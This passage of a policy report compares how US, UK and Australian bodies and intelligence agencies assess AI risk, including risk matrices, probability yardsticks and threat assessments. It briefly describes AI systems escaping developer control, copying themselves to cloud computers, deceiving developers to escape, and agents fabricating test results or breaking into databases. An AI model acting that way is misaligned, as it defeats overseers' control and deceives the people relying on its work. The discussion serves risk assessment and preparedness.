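The same calculation doesn't work for AI. There have been no global AI catastrophes to count, and it isn't clear how many years to count over. Suppose we count ten years. If the annual probability of a catastrophe is *p*, the chance of getting through all ten without one is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 26%. So ten years without a catastrophe are compatible with almost no risk, and also with a risk so high that a catastrophe within 30 years would be nearly certain. The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year. That is reasonable for volcanoes, but the risk from AI may change as developers release more capable systems and more people use them.

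Estimating AI risk through AI's effect on other hazards doesn't solve the problem either. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. Even if someone proved that AI raises that chance by a tenth, the estimates would still range from almost nothing to nearly 90%.

Willis and colleagues therefore describe AI risk as deeply uncertain, meaning that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. They mention several surveys that produced estimates. In a 2022 survey, 559 machine learning researchers gave a median of 5% for the chance that advanced AI's long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad". Similar surveys found 5% in 2016 and 2% in 2019. In a separate study, 80 participants, 32 of them with AI expertise, put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. Only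 this last figure comes close to the period that Congress asked about, because the long-run question sets no date. Willis and colleagues used the surveys to show what people in the field believed, and did not adopt any of the numbers.

The assessment gives two reasons for not focusing on probabilities. The first is that evidence about new or poorly understood risks is so sparse that any estimate would warrant little confidence, even one from a formal procedure for collecting expert judgements. The second is that the six hazards arise in very different ways, so ranking them by probability times consequence would hide more than it revealed. The assessment focuses instead on how each catastrophe might unfold, because this shows which steps are poorly understood and where someone could intervene.

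The first reason is a good reason not to present 5% as comparable to the volcano figure, but a less convincing reason to leave it out of the summary. The summary table includes the range of estimates for nuclear war, which also rest heavily on judgement, but lists AI catastrophe only as "deeply uncertain". Someone who reads only the table would not learn that AI researchers had given estimates. The assessment could have included the survey results there with a warning about their quality.

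### Is the risk rising?

Willis and colleagues concluded that overall global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the next decade.

| Hazard | Likelihood in the summary | Evidence | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | No figure, "deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Increasing, but with very large uncertainty |
| Asteroids and comets | One about 3 km wide every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations | Constant or decreasing |
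| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear evidence of past eruptions, but an incomplete record | Constant |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Increasing |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades | Increasing |
| Pandemics | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens | Increasing |

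The researchers listed the risk from AI as "increasing" in their table, but in the text they wrote that the uncertainties made it difficult to determine any change with confidence. The two statements are consistent if "increasing" is a best guess. They based that rating on AI becoming more capable and more widely used. They also thought that international agreement on rules and better safety methods could reduce the risk, and that AI could help with other hazards, for example by speeding up vaccine development or the detection of asteroids.

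Some of the material on AI was already out of date when the report came out. The report gives BERT, a language model from 2018, as an example alongside GPT-4, and calls the European Union's AI Act "proposed", although the Act had entered into force in August 2024. Outdated material matters much more for AI than for a risk like volcanoes, because a view of AI's next 30 years depends heavily on what the latest systems can do.

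Willis and colleagues listed several options for reducing the risk: building safer systems, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, monitoring systems after release, being able to withdraw them, and pausing development until safety protocols exist. These options are not a detailed programme like the Gladstone plan. Their main recommendations apply to all six hazards and include more federally funded research, more international cooperation, and planning that tests strategies against many different scenarios.

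For the other five hazards, the assessment listed measures for recovering from a catastrophe, such as food stockpiles, evacuation and faster development of medicines. Its entry for AI was "not applicable", because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. This is hard to reconcile with its main argument, that AI is dangerous mostly because it makes nuclear war and pandemics more likely. If that is right, preparations for those disasters are also preparations for AI. Shelters and food stocks would help after a nuclear war even if a false alarm from an AI system had started it.

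## How does a national risk register score a threat, and where does it put AI?

The American assessment gave no likelihood for an AI catastrophe, but British officials must give every risk in the National Risk Register a likelihood and an impact to place it on the register's grid. AI affects the scores of several risks in the register but has no entry of its own, mainly because officials score events, and AI is a technology that could cause many different events.

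### How a risk gets its score

The register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document that the UK government shares with local resilience forums, which plan for emergencies in each area. Under the government's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition, the department or other body responsible for a risk also rates it. Its staff know the subject, but they may be rating an emergency that their own department has to prevent. A high rating could embarrass the department or help it ask for money, so the rating could be biased up or down.

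Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and local areas review the risks. The UK government's guide to the 2026 register describes this review as a way to avoid groupthink, but does not explain who makes the final decision if a panel and a department disagree.

Owners rate a reasonable worst-case scenario, which must specify details such as where a flood happens and how long it lasts. The river flooding scenario is two weeks of flooding in a large urban area, with some people losing electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The owner then puts the scenario in one of five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% or above 25%. The top of each of the three middle bands is five times the bottom. Bands this wide suit rough estimates, because an official who can't tell a 6% chance from an 8% chance can often still tell either from 1%.

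Officials score impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) by considering seven kinds of harm: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The score depends mainly on the most severe consequences, so an event that kills few people can still rate highly if it would severely disrupt essential services. Scores can change without any change in the danger. In 2026 officials raised the impact of a water infrastructure failure to 5 because further analysis had shown much worse effects on essential services than they had expected.

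The 2026 edition has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks, including cyber attacks on water infrastructure and police systems. Several of the additions followed real events. The entry for "digital resilience failure" draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, and the water infrastructure entry draws on reported attacks on that sector. Dangers without a precedent are at a disadvantage, because a scenario is much easier to describe and score after something like it has happened.

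The grid also places each risk in a single cell, which makes the scores look more precise than they are. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the government put the likelihood of a digital outage at from 1% to above 25%, and its impact at from moderate to catastrophic. Each range covers three of the five levels on its scale.

### The pandemic entry

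The guide's entry for a future pandemic shows how much a rating depends on the scenario. Officials assume that an unknown pathogen, "disease X", causes illness in up to half the population, and that health and social care services face much higher demand for several years. They rate the impact as catastrophic and the likelihood as 5–25% over five years.

The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) covers the next five years, as the register does. Le Net (2026), in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, reported that the agency put the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic above 25%. This figure is probably compatible with the register's, despite the apparent conflict, because the two seem to describe different events. A mild pandemic like the swine flu of 2009 would count towards the agency's figure but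 would be far less severe than the register's scenario. Combining the agency's likelihood with the register's severity would therefore make pandemics look worse than either document does.

### Where AI appears

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, as Tech Monitor reported at the time. The government did not score it because it had decided to leave chronic risks out of that edition's ratings, so that emergency planners would find the register easier to use. It promised a separate process for chronic risks, which led to the Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025.

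The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science developed a different method for the Analysis because they judged that conventional assessments of probability and impact work less well for widespread, lasting problems. They reviewed the literature on each risk and had experts from government and universities challenge the result. They then described how each risk might develop, using existing government scenarios or holding workshops where none existed. Finally, they mapped which risks were likely to make others worse. The UK government says the document "is not about predicting the future".

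It comes with an exercise for businesses and other organisations. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short scenarios in which they combine. In the government's example, AI-designed ransomware makes cyber attacks more frequent and severe, and firms can't defend themselves because too few people have the right skills. The group then works out the consequences up to 20 years ahead and decides what to change now. This could well help a firm find weaknesses in its plans, but it does not estimate how likely the scenario is.

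The four-page AI entry concentrates on frontier AI. It covers biased outputs, data poisoning (planting harmful material in training data), disinformation, fraud, sexual abuse images, job losses and the concentration of power in a few technology companies, and it includes a figure showing the growth of computing power. In the short term, the entry forecasts that easier access to AI will help less sophisticated attackers. Its longer-term uncertainties include an arms race that would make international agreement harder. The entry doesn't mention loss of control by name, but it does say that AI may advance faster than safety measures.

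The Analysis has no scores, so a reader can't tell whether officials worry more about AI or about plant pests, which have the same kind of entry. It is also a snapshot, and the government plans to publish a new edition before the current Parliament ends, which could be as late as 2029.

AI also enters the register indirectly. Whenever officials update the acute risks, the owner of each one has to show how chronic risks such as AI affect it. The map in the Analysis links AI to cyber attacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, since frontier AI might help someone design a bioweapon. According to the guide, AI can automate the launch of a cyber attack and let less skilled people carry one out. This approach is sensible where AI makes a familiar danger worse, but the public ratings don't show how much of a risk comes from AI. A rating may not even change when AI makes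 an attack much more likely. If the chance of an attack rose from 6% to 20%, it would more than triple but stay in the same band.

According to Jarvis, the science department's AI Risk Register covers the full range of AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes loss-of-control scenarios. The government does not appear to have published any of the register, so outsiders don't know what the scenarios are, whether they have scores or who reviewed them. Asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control, Jarvis replied only that officials keep all its risks under review.

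In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the science department, answered a related question about how the government coordinates its preparations for loss of control. He said that the AI Security Institute studies whether AI systems could evade human control and funds research on making systems behave as intended, with up to £27 million available. He added that the government would legislate where there was evidence of serious gaps. These efforts aim to understand and prevent loss of control, but he did not name any arrangement for responding if prevention failed.

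Some of the dangers in the AI entry, such as job losses, clearly fit the government's definition of a chronic risk. One form of loss of control, a system escaping from its developer, doesn't fit because it would be a discrete event requiring an emergency response. The government could give that event an entry in the register and leave the rest of AI in the Analysis, since cyber security already appears in both.

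Britain prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, whatever the cause, which is a possible defence of the present arrangement. If an AI system shut down the power grid, the plans for a power cut would still apply. But some of the response would be specific to AI. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, imagine an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Plans for power cuts don't establish who would detect the model, which agency would take charge, or whether that agency would have the legal power to make the cloud companies shut it down.

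### An Australian attempt to score AI

In 2025 an Australian charity, Good Ancestors, applied the British method directly to AI. The Australian government did not commission the study. The Productivity Commission, an official advisory body, had called for a pause on new AI rules until the government had worked out which risks existing regulators could handle, and the study tried to answer that question. It surveyed 64 experts from universities, law firms and AI laboratories, according to its press release, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025).

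The experts considered five threats. "Unreliable agent actions" are harms from an AI agent that fails at what its user wanted, for instance by inventing the results of a security test. "Unauthorised agent actions" are harms from an agent that competently does something its user did not want, such as breaking into a database to finish a piece of market research. The other three were misuse of models with public weights, access to dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons, and loss of control.

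The survey asked how likely each threat was to cause "moderate" or greater harm in Australia within five years, meaning at least 9 deaths, more than 18 casualties or more than A$20 million in economic cost. In a separate question, it asked how severe the harm could be if it happened. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to an Australian government consultation, gives the results as shares of the experts:

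| Threat | Thought at least moderate harm likely (55% chance or more) | Expected at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in costs | Expected over 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs | Thought government measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 71% | 48% | Not given | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 47% | 43% | 9% | 80% |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 52% | 67% | 17% | 86% |
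| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 42% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 54% | 93% |

The group estimated a 10–20% chance of loss of control over five years, and the median expert rated its severity as catastrophic, the highest level. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025), an article by the study's researchers, compares these results with the British register. It concludes that loss of control is comparable to pandemics "in likelihood and consequence" and that all five AI threats exceed traditional ones such as terrorist attacks on public transport.

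The comparison with pandemics seems to combine answers about two different events. The 10–20% is the chance of *at least moderate* harm, which an incident costing A$21 million would satisfy. The catastrophic rating describes how bad things could get. In the British register, both the likelihood and the impact of a pandemic belong to the same scenario, with up to half the population ill. To put loss of control beside it, one would need the chance of a *catastrophic* loss of control:

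P(catastrophic) = P(at least moderate) × P(catastrophic, given at least moderate).

The survey asked about the first term on the right, the probability of an incident that does moderate harm, but not the second, the share of those incidents that would become catastrophic. The comparison with a pandemic holds only if the product is at least 5%, the bottom of the pandemic's band. That requires the second term to be at least 50% if the first is 10%, or at least 25% if the first is 20%. The survey's 54% figure can't be used as the second term, because it is the share of experts who chose "catastrophic", and they weren't asked how probable they thought that outcome was.

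If an AI system out of anyone's control would either be caught quickly or do enormous damage, the second term might well be above a half, in which case the authors are right. For most hazards, though, small incidents are much more common than large ones. If that is also true of AI, loss of control belongs in a lower band than pandemics.

The comparison also has smaller problems. "Moderate" is the second of five levels in the Australian key, at 9–40 deaths, but the third in the British register, where it extends to 200 according to Infosecurity Magazine. Some of the Australian severities are for harm per year, whereas the register scores a single emergency. The catastrophic level also has no upper limit. If half of Britain's roughly 69 million people fell ill and one in a thousand of them died, about 35,000 people would die, far more than the 1,000 at which the Australian key's top level begins.

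The exercise still put loss of control into a form that people can argue about, which the British government has not done in public. However, the charity campaigns for an Australian AI Act, and a different organisation might have invited different experts.

### Two years or five

The comparison with terrorism has another difficulty. British officials rate malicious risks over two years and all others over five, while the Australian experts gave five-year figures for everything. If the annual chance of an event stays constant, a five-year probability *P*₅ converts to a two-year one as follows:

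*P*₂ = 1 − (1 − *P*₅)^(2/5).

Access to dangerous capabilities is clearly a malicious threat. The experts put its likelihood at 40–50% over five years, which would fall in the top British band. Over two years, the period Britain uses to rate a terrorist attack, that becomes about 18–24%, which is one band lower. The five-year figure therefore can't be compared directly with the British terrorism rating, and the article in The Strategist does not mention any adjustment for the different periods.

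Loss of control is harder to classify. A developer who loses control of a system by mistake has had an accident, which the British would assess over five years. Someone who deliberately releases a dangerous system has attacked people, so officials would look only two years ahead. A system that deceives its developers in order to escape doesn't fit either category well. Over two years, the experts' 10–20% becomes about 4.1–8.5%. The lower part of that range falls into the 1–5% band and the upper part stays in the 5–25% band, with the dividing line at about 12% over five years. The same conversion works for every band:

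| Band on the British scale | Five-year probability that would put a malicious risk in this band |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2% | Below 0.5% |
| 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 1–5% | 2.5–12% |
| 5–25% | 12–51% |
| Above 25% | Above 51% |

The decision to call a threat malicious can therefore lower its rating even if everybody agrees on how dangerous it is.

The effect is larger for a growing threat, because more of the danger lies in the later years. Suppose the rate of loss-of-control incidents doubles every year and the five-year chance is again 10–20%. The chance over the first two years is only about 1.0–2.1%, at the lower end of the 1–5% band. Malicious threats change quickly, which is a good reason to revise their ratings often, but assessing a fast-growing threat over two years makes it look smaller than it would over five.

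The period used to be much longer. An early version of the classified assessment looked 20 years ahead, according to the UK government's *Fact Sheet 2*. A growing threat would score much higher over 20 years, though few people would trust a forecast about AI that far ahead.

### Criticism and reform

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that risk matrices can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate the smaller risk higher. Suppose one emergency has a 26% chance of killing 210 people and another has a 24% chance of killing 1,000. On the Australian key, both have the same severity, 201–1,000 deaths. On the British likelihood scale, the first goes in the top band and the second in the band below, so the first looks worse. But the expected number of deaths is about 55 for the first (0.26 × 210) and 240 for the second (0.24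 × 1,000).

Cox found that risk matrices do worst when the more likely risks tend to be less severe. The Australian answers roughly fit that pattern, since loss of control came last for likelihood and first for catastrophic harm. The underlying estimates would be more useful than grid positions for dividing a budget among the five threats.

The British government can reply that it doesn't use the grid to divide a budget. Planners mainly need to know which emergencies deserve a plan and what each would involve, and rough bands may be enough for that. The reply is less convincing when people use the grid to argue that one danger is as serious as another, as the Australian authors did.

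Other critics have focused on the British process. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee complained that it was too secretive and dealt poorly with severe but unlikely events. The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, criticised the reliance on a single worst-case scenario for each risk and recommended that officials consider a wider range of scenarios, long-term risks, and how emergencies can make each other worse. Officials had been right that a pandemic was one of the greatest dangers, for example, but their plan failed against Covid-19 because it was for influenza. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic was at the top of the register from 2008 to 2020, but that the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as they did with Covid-19.

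The same could easily happen with AI. If officials added one loss-of-control scenario to the register, departments might prepare for a model escaping from an American laboratory but not for one that an attacker had stolen and altered. Mengesha and colleagues give an American example of how the choice of scenarios can distort planning. Of the 15 scenarios the US government once used to decide what its emergency services should be able to do, 12 involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities leaned heavily towards terrorism too.

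The government has since published much more of the classified assessment, and the Chronic Risks Analysis covers the kind of long-term danger that the Inquiry wanted officials to consider. The pandemic entry now assumes an unknown pathogen instead of influenza. Officials also update the register when the evidence changes. In a report on its Resilience Action Plan, the UK government (2026) announced a call for views on its review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which sets the framework for responding to emergencies. But the scores still depend on reasonable worst-case scenarios. The guide rates only the pandemic scenario it describes, although it warns that the share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower than half.

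Mengesha and colleagues think these reforms do not solve the problem for AI, because the classified assessment leaves out emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. They are only partly right about the two years, since the 2026 guide allows five for accidents and other non-malicious risks. The minimum likelihood probably isn't what keeps AI out either. A chance of 1 in 100,000 a year is about 0.005% over five years. In one study cited by Willis and colleagues, participants put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. Spread evenly over 25 years, that is about 1% over five, so an official would have to cut the estimate by a factor of more than 200 for AI to fall below the minimum.

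Their stronger argument is that governments can prepare without agreeing on a probability. They propose writing a varied set of scenarios and asking what the state would need to be able to do in each. The four threats they chose were loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. For each threat, they combined three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended, to get eight kinds of scenario. They then rated each government capability by whether it would help, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. Capabilities that help in many scenarios rank highest.

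In a trial, team members rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Coordination within government and with other countries ranked highly under most of the prioritization rules they tried. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail. The researchers rightly put little weight on these rankings because they had so few ratings.

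Britain already does something similar for other emergencies. The government's National Capabilities Assessment covers 23 response capabilities, and in 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, officials had a team look for weaknesses in it for the first time. The government could extend the assessment to AI without settling how likely loss of control is. But probability would still matter. The approach gives every scenario equal weight, however far-fetched, and when two scenarios fitted the same description, the researchers kept the more severe one. A government that can't afford all 65 capabilities would still have to decide which scenarios to take seriously.

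## How do intelligence agencies express their judgements about AI threats?

Officials who score risks for the British register put each one in a numerical band. Intelligence analysts mostly use terms such as "likely" or "almost certain" instead. In Britain each of these terms stands for a fixed range of probability, so a reader can convert many of the agencies' judgements about AI into rough numbers. Finding out what evidence the judgements rest on is much harder, because some of it is secret.

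### How an intelligence assessment differs from a scientific review

Bengio and colleagues worked from published research, which others can check and dispute. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises Britain on defending its computer systems, also draws on classified intelligence and information from industry. Its published assessments of AI cite almost none of this evidence. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) has a team that maintains standards for more than 1,700 analysts across government, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation. PHIA's common standards (2025) require analysts to keep a fully referenced copy of each assessment, but this copy is for audit.

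An intelligence assessment has a customer, such as a minister who needs to make a decision, and normally answers that customer's question. Analysts sometimes write without a request, especially to give early warning. The UK government's *The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* expects analysts to help customers refine their questions, and to keep their integrity when a customer challenges the answer. Answering the customer's question makes an assessment more useful to that customer, but it may leave out what other readers most want to know.

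Customers have little time, so the main conclusions come first as "key judgements", often one sentence each. Under the standards, a judgement should contain a hypothesis, a probability word and a timeframe, and events should be able to prove it wrong.

Intelligence analysts also have to estimate what an adversary wants. In a January 2024 assessment, the NCSC listed intent alongside skills and resources, and rated it as high for hostile states and opportunistic for less skilled hackers. Tests of an AI model can show what it is able to do, but not whether a foreign government plans to use it in an attack. An intercepted message might show that, but the government may be hiding its plans or spreading false ones, so the standards tell analysts to consider "denial and deception".

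### The probability yardstick

Analysts in Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed a common vocabulary for likelihood in the early 2000s, according to the UK government. The current version, the probability yardstick, appears in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025):

| Word | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
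| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure like 55% would look too precise. The ranges make sure analyst and reader mean the same thing by a word. They also stop analysts from using "might", which fits almost any probability.

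Some of the words could still mislead someone who hasn't seen the table. A "realistic possibility" is slightly less likely than not. An "unlikely" event has between a quarter and about a third of a chance of happening, which is high for a disaster. The register gives a different impression of the same probabilities. Officials put a catastrophic pandemic in its second-highest likelihood band, which runs from 5% to 25%. On the yardstick, most of that range is either "highly unlikely" or falls in a gap between terms.

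The yardstick works worst for rare events. "Remote chance" covers both a 5% chance and a one-in-a-million chance, although the first is 50,000 times as likely. The register divides the same range into three bands. If an agency called an AI catastrophe a remote chance, a planner would not know whether to prepare for it or ignore it.

### Likely, but with low confidence

Analysts state how probable an event is separately from their analytic confidence, which is how well founded the judgement is. They rate their confidence high, moderate or low based on the information they have, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They should also briefly explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

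An analyst might write, "It is likely that this group will use AI to attack a British port within a year, but our confidence is low because we rely on one untested source." The analyst thinks the chance of an attack is 55–75% but could easily change that estimate after hearing from a second source.

The two scales are separate because estimates with the same probability can differ in how much new evidence it would take to change them. Suppose one analyst knows of 20 similar groups, 13 of which carried out attacks, and another knows of 200, of which 130 did. Both would put the chance of an attack at 65%, or "likely". Each then learns of ten more groups that never attacked. The first analyst's estimate falls to 13/30, or 43%, which is only a "realistic possibility". The second's falls to 130/210, or 62%, which is still "likely". Intelligence analysts rarely have counts like these, but their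 estimates differ in the same way.

Low confidence should be common in judgements about AI, since the technology changes quickly and the third criterion counts against any forecast about it. A low rating gives the customer a reason to ask for more evidence and to avoid plans that only work if the estimate is right.

### Britain's cyber security centre on AI

In May 2025 the NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, its main public assessment of how AI will help attackers. The table lists the report's key judgements, followed by two judgements from the body of the text.

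| Judgement | Word | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep making parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, so threats will become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| A digital divide will separate systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats from a large proportion that are more vulnerable | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| Keeping pace with frontier AI will be critical to cyber resilience for the next decade | Almost certain | 95% or more |
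| The growing use of AI in British technology, particularly critical infrastructure, will give attackers more to aim at | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| Insufficient cyber security will give capable attackers more opportunity to misuse AI | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| More states and other groups will get access to AI-enabled intrusion tools | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
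| Someone will develop fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish, by 2027 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | 5% or less |

The NCSC explained the digital divide mainly by speed. When a software company announces a flaw and releases a fix, attackers try to exploit the flaw on systems that haven't been updated. The time between announcement and attack had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC thought AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Organisations that can install fixes within days, perhaps with the help of AI, should be able to keep up, but those that take weeks will be exposed to attack. The NCSC was especially worried about poorly secured computers that control physical equipment.

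The probabilities are consistent: if there is at most a 5% chance that access to defensive AI will be universal, there is at least a 95% chance that some organisations will go without it. But this doesn't by itself establish the NCSC's conclusion that a large proportion of systems will be more vulnerable, because the organisations without access might account for only a few systems. That conclusion needs further evidence about how organisations maintain their systems, and the published text gives little.

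The 40–50% judgement about critical systems applies only if defences lag or stay the same, a condition that a reader could easily miss. The NCSC didn't estimate how likely that is. If the chance of it were one in two, and critical systems would otherwise become no more vulnerable, the overall chance would be 0.5 × 40–50%, or 20–25%, which is around the border between "highly unlikely" and "unlikely".

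Some of the five "almost certain" judgements would have been hard to get wrong. Insufficient cyber security gives attackers more opportunities almost by definition, and it is hard to imagine what would show that keeping pace with frontier AI had not been critical. By PHIA's own standard, a judgement should be more than a truism. The judgement about fully automated attacks is much more useful, because it could clearly turn out to be wrong and defenders can learn from it whether to expect skilled people or software working alone.

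### What changed after January 2024

Sixteen months earlier, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* had covered the two years to the start of 2026. NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks, mainly by improving attackers' existing methods. It repeated both points in 2025.

The kind of attack that worried the NCSC changed most. In 2024 it expected AI to help attackers mainly with social engineering, which means tricking people into clicking a link or giving away a password. It expected novices to gain the most, though from a low base, because AI could write convincing messages without the spelling mistakes that often reveal a fraud. For the most capable states, it saw only a realistic possibility that AI would improve their malware and exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). It expected AI to give little or no help with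 moving through a network after breaking in.

By 2025 the NCSC judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI that helps people find and exploit flaws in software. It also judged it highly likely that skilled attackers would use AI to get better at finding "zero-days", flaws for which no fix exists. The two assessments address slightly different questions, and the second covers a period further into the future, so the move from "realistic possibility" to "highly likely" may overstate how far the analysts changed their minds. But it clearly points to greater concern about technically advanced attacks.

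The earlier assessment assumed no significant breakthrough in AI that would transform society. The later one drops this assumption and warns that "technical surprise is likely". It also covers attacks on AI systems themselves, which the first left out. Under the standards, analysts should explain how their judgements differ from earlier ones, but the NCSC said publicly only that the second assessment built on the first. Readers therefore can't tell whether the analysts had new intelligence, had seen better AI models or had just asked a broader question.

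Neither published assessment gives confidence ratings. This is a serious gap because readers cannot tell whether "highly likely" rests on several good sources inside hostile states or on a reasonable guess from public research.

### The American assessment

The March 2026 Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026), which mainly covers the following year, calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century". Its section on AI is about a page long and mostly covers competition between states. It describes China as the most capable competitor and says that China aims to replace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030. It also says that armed forces have used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and that AI could help them design weapons or operate drones with less human control.

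The agencies treat AI mainly as a tool of rival states and a source of national power. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a force that shapes other threats rather than a separate threat. AI isn't among the agencies' top concerns for the American homeland, which include drug trafficking, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

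US intelligence agencies recognise that AI could itself be dangerous. They wrote that it was essential for humans to keep control of the machines, and that developers should reduce the risks of AI autonomy before wide deployment. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, was more explicit when she spoke to the Senate of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people" (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). But neither she nor the written assessment described how this could happen or how likely it was.

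The agencies use no probability words in the AI section. Elsewhere they use "probably" and "almost certainly" freely, and they project that the number of missiles able to reach the United States will grow from over 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They also use probability words in the section on cyber threats, but don't mention AI there. However, Gabbard told senators that AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats, and gave the example of a data-extortion operation in August 2025 in which the attackers used an AI tool. Defense One reported that China ran the operation, but Gabbard didn't identify the attackers in her prepared remarks.

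The assessment's treatment of AI has also changed from year to year. Defense One found that the 2024 edition had warned about AI-generated propaganda, surveillance and the possible development of new chemical weapons. The 2025 edition mentioned Russian deepfakes, but the latest has no meaningful discussion of AI in disinformation or election interference. The agencies may now consider these threats less serious, or may have discussed them only in secret. Politics may also explain the change, since Defense One notes that the Trump administration had been dismantling efforts against misinformation. Gabbard said that the assessment followed the order of priorities in the president's National Security Strategy, so its order doesn't purely reflect the agencies' own judgement of which threats are most dangerous.

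### What secrecy costs the reader

The agencies have good reason to withhold some of what they know, because a hostile government could use it to identify their sources. But, as with the British register, readers often can't tell why something is missing. The National Interest (2026) praised the American assessment's analysis of cyber threats but complained that it hedged on specific operations that adversaries were already conducting. The agencies may have been unsure about these operations, or they may have known a great deal that they couldn't publish. Their foreword offered more information "in a classified setting", but only to policymakers.

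Agencies could publish more about how confident they are in their judgements without naming a source. This carries some risk, because a rival that saw a high confidence rating on a judgement about its secret plans would know that somebody had disclosed them. The risk seems much smaller for general judgements, such as whether criminals will use more AI. The NCSC could publish confidence ratings for those and withhold the ratings for sensitive judgements.

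When an agency says nothing publicly, the public has to rely on second-hand accounts of its findings. On 11 June 2026 Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. He attributed this account to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects government communications. The Associated Press confirmed his words in a report that KIRO 7 published as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The NSA declined to comment and does not appear to have confirmed the account since.

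An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a more limited account, saying that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the systems together. The model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, the official said, but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. Exploiting a vulnerability is much harder than finding one. Many people mistook the authorised test for a real breach. Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of The Economist, had quoted Warner accurately online but later said that the line had lost crucial context as it spread, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

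The two versions would justify different levels of alarm, and the public can't tell which is closer to the truth. SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* points out that the NSA has not disclosed what it found. Outsiders would need to know how much access the model had at the start, how much help people gave it, how serious the flaws were and whether other models could do the same. More than 100 cyber security specialists wrote to the administration to oppose its restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos models, which they called "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right, the test is evidence about frontier AI in general, and restricting one company's models would do little to reduce the danger.

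Official statements about an incident can leave out AI's role in it. When the NSA's classified network failed in November 2026, the agency described a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance", according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. Jay Clayton, by then Director of National Intelligence, linked the failure to urgent fixes for flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web uses. AI had helped to uncover those flaws, but the NSA's statement did not reveal this.

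## What does government testing of AI models add to an assessment?

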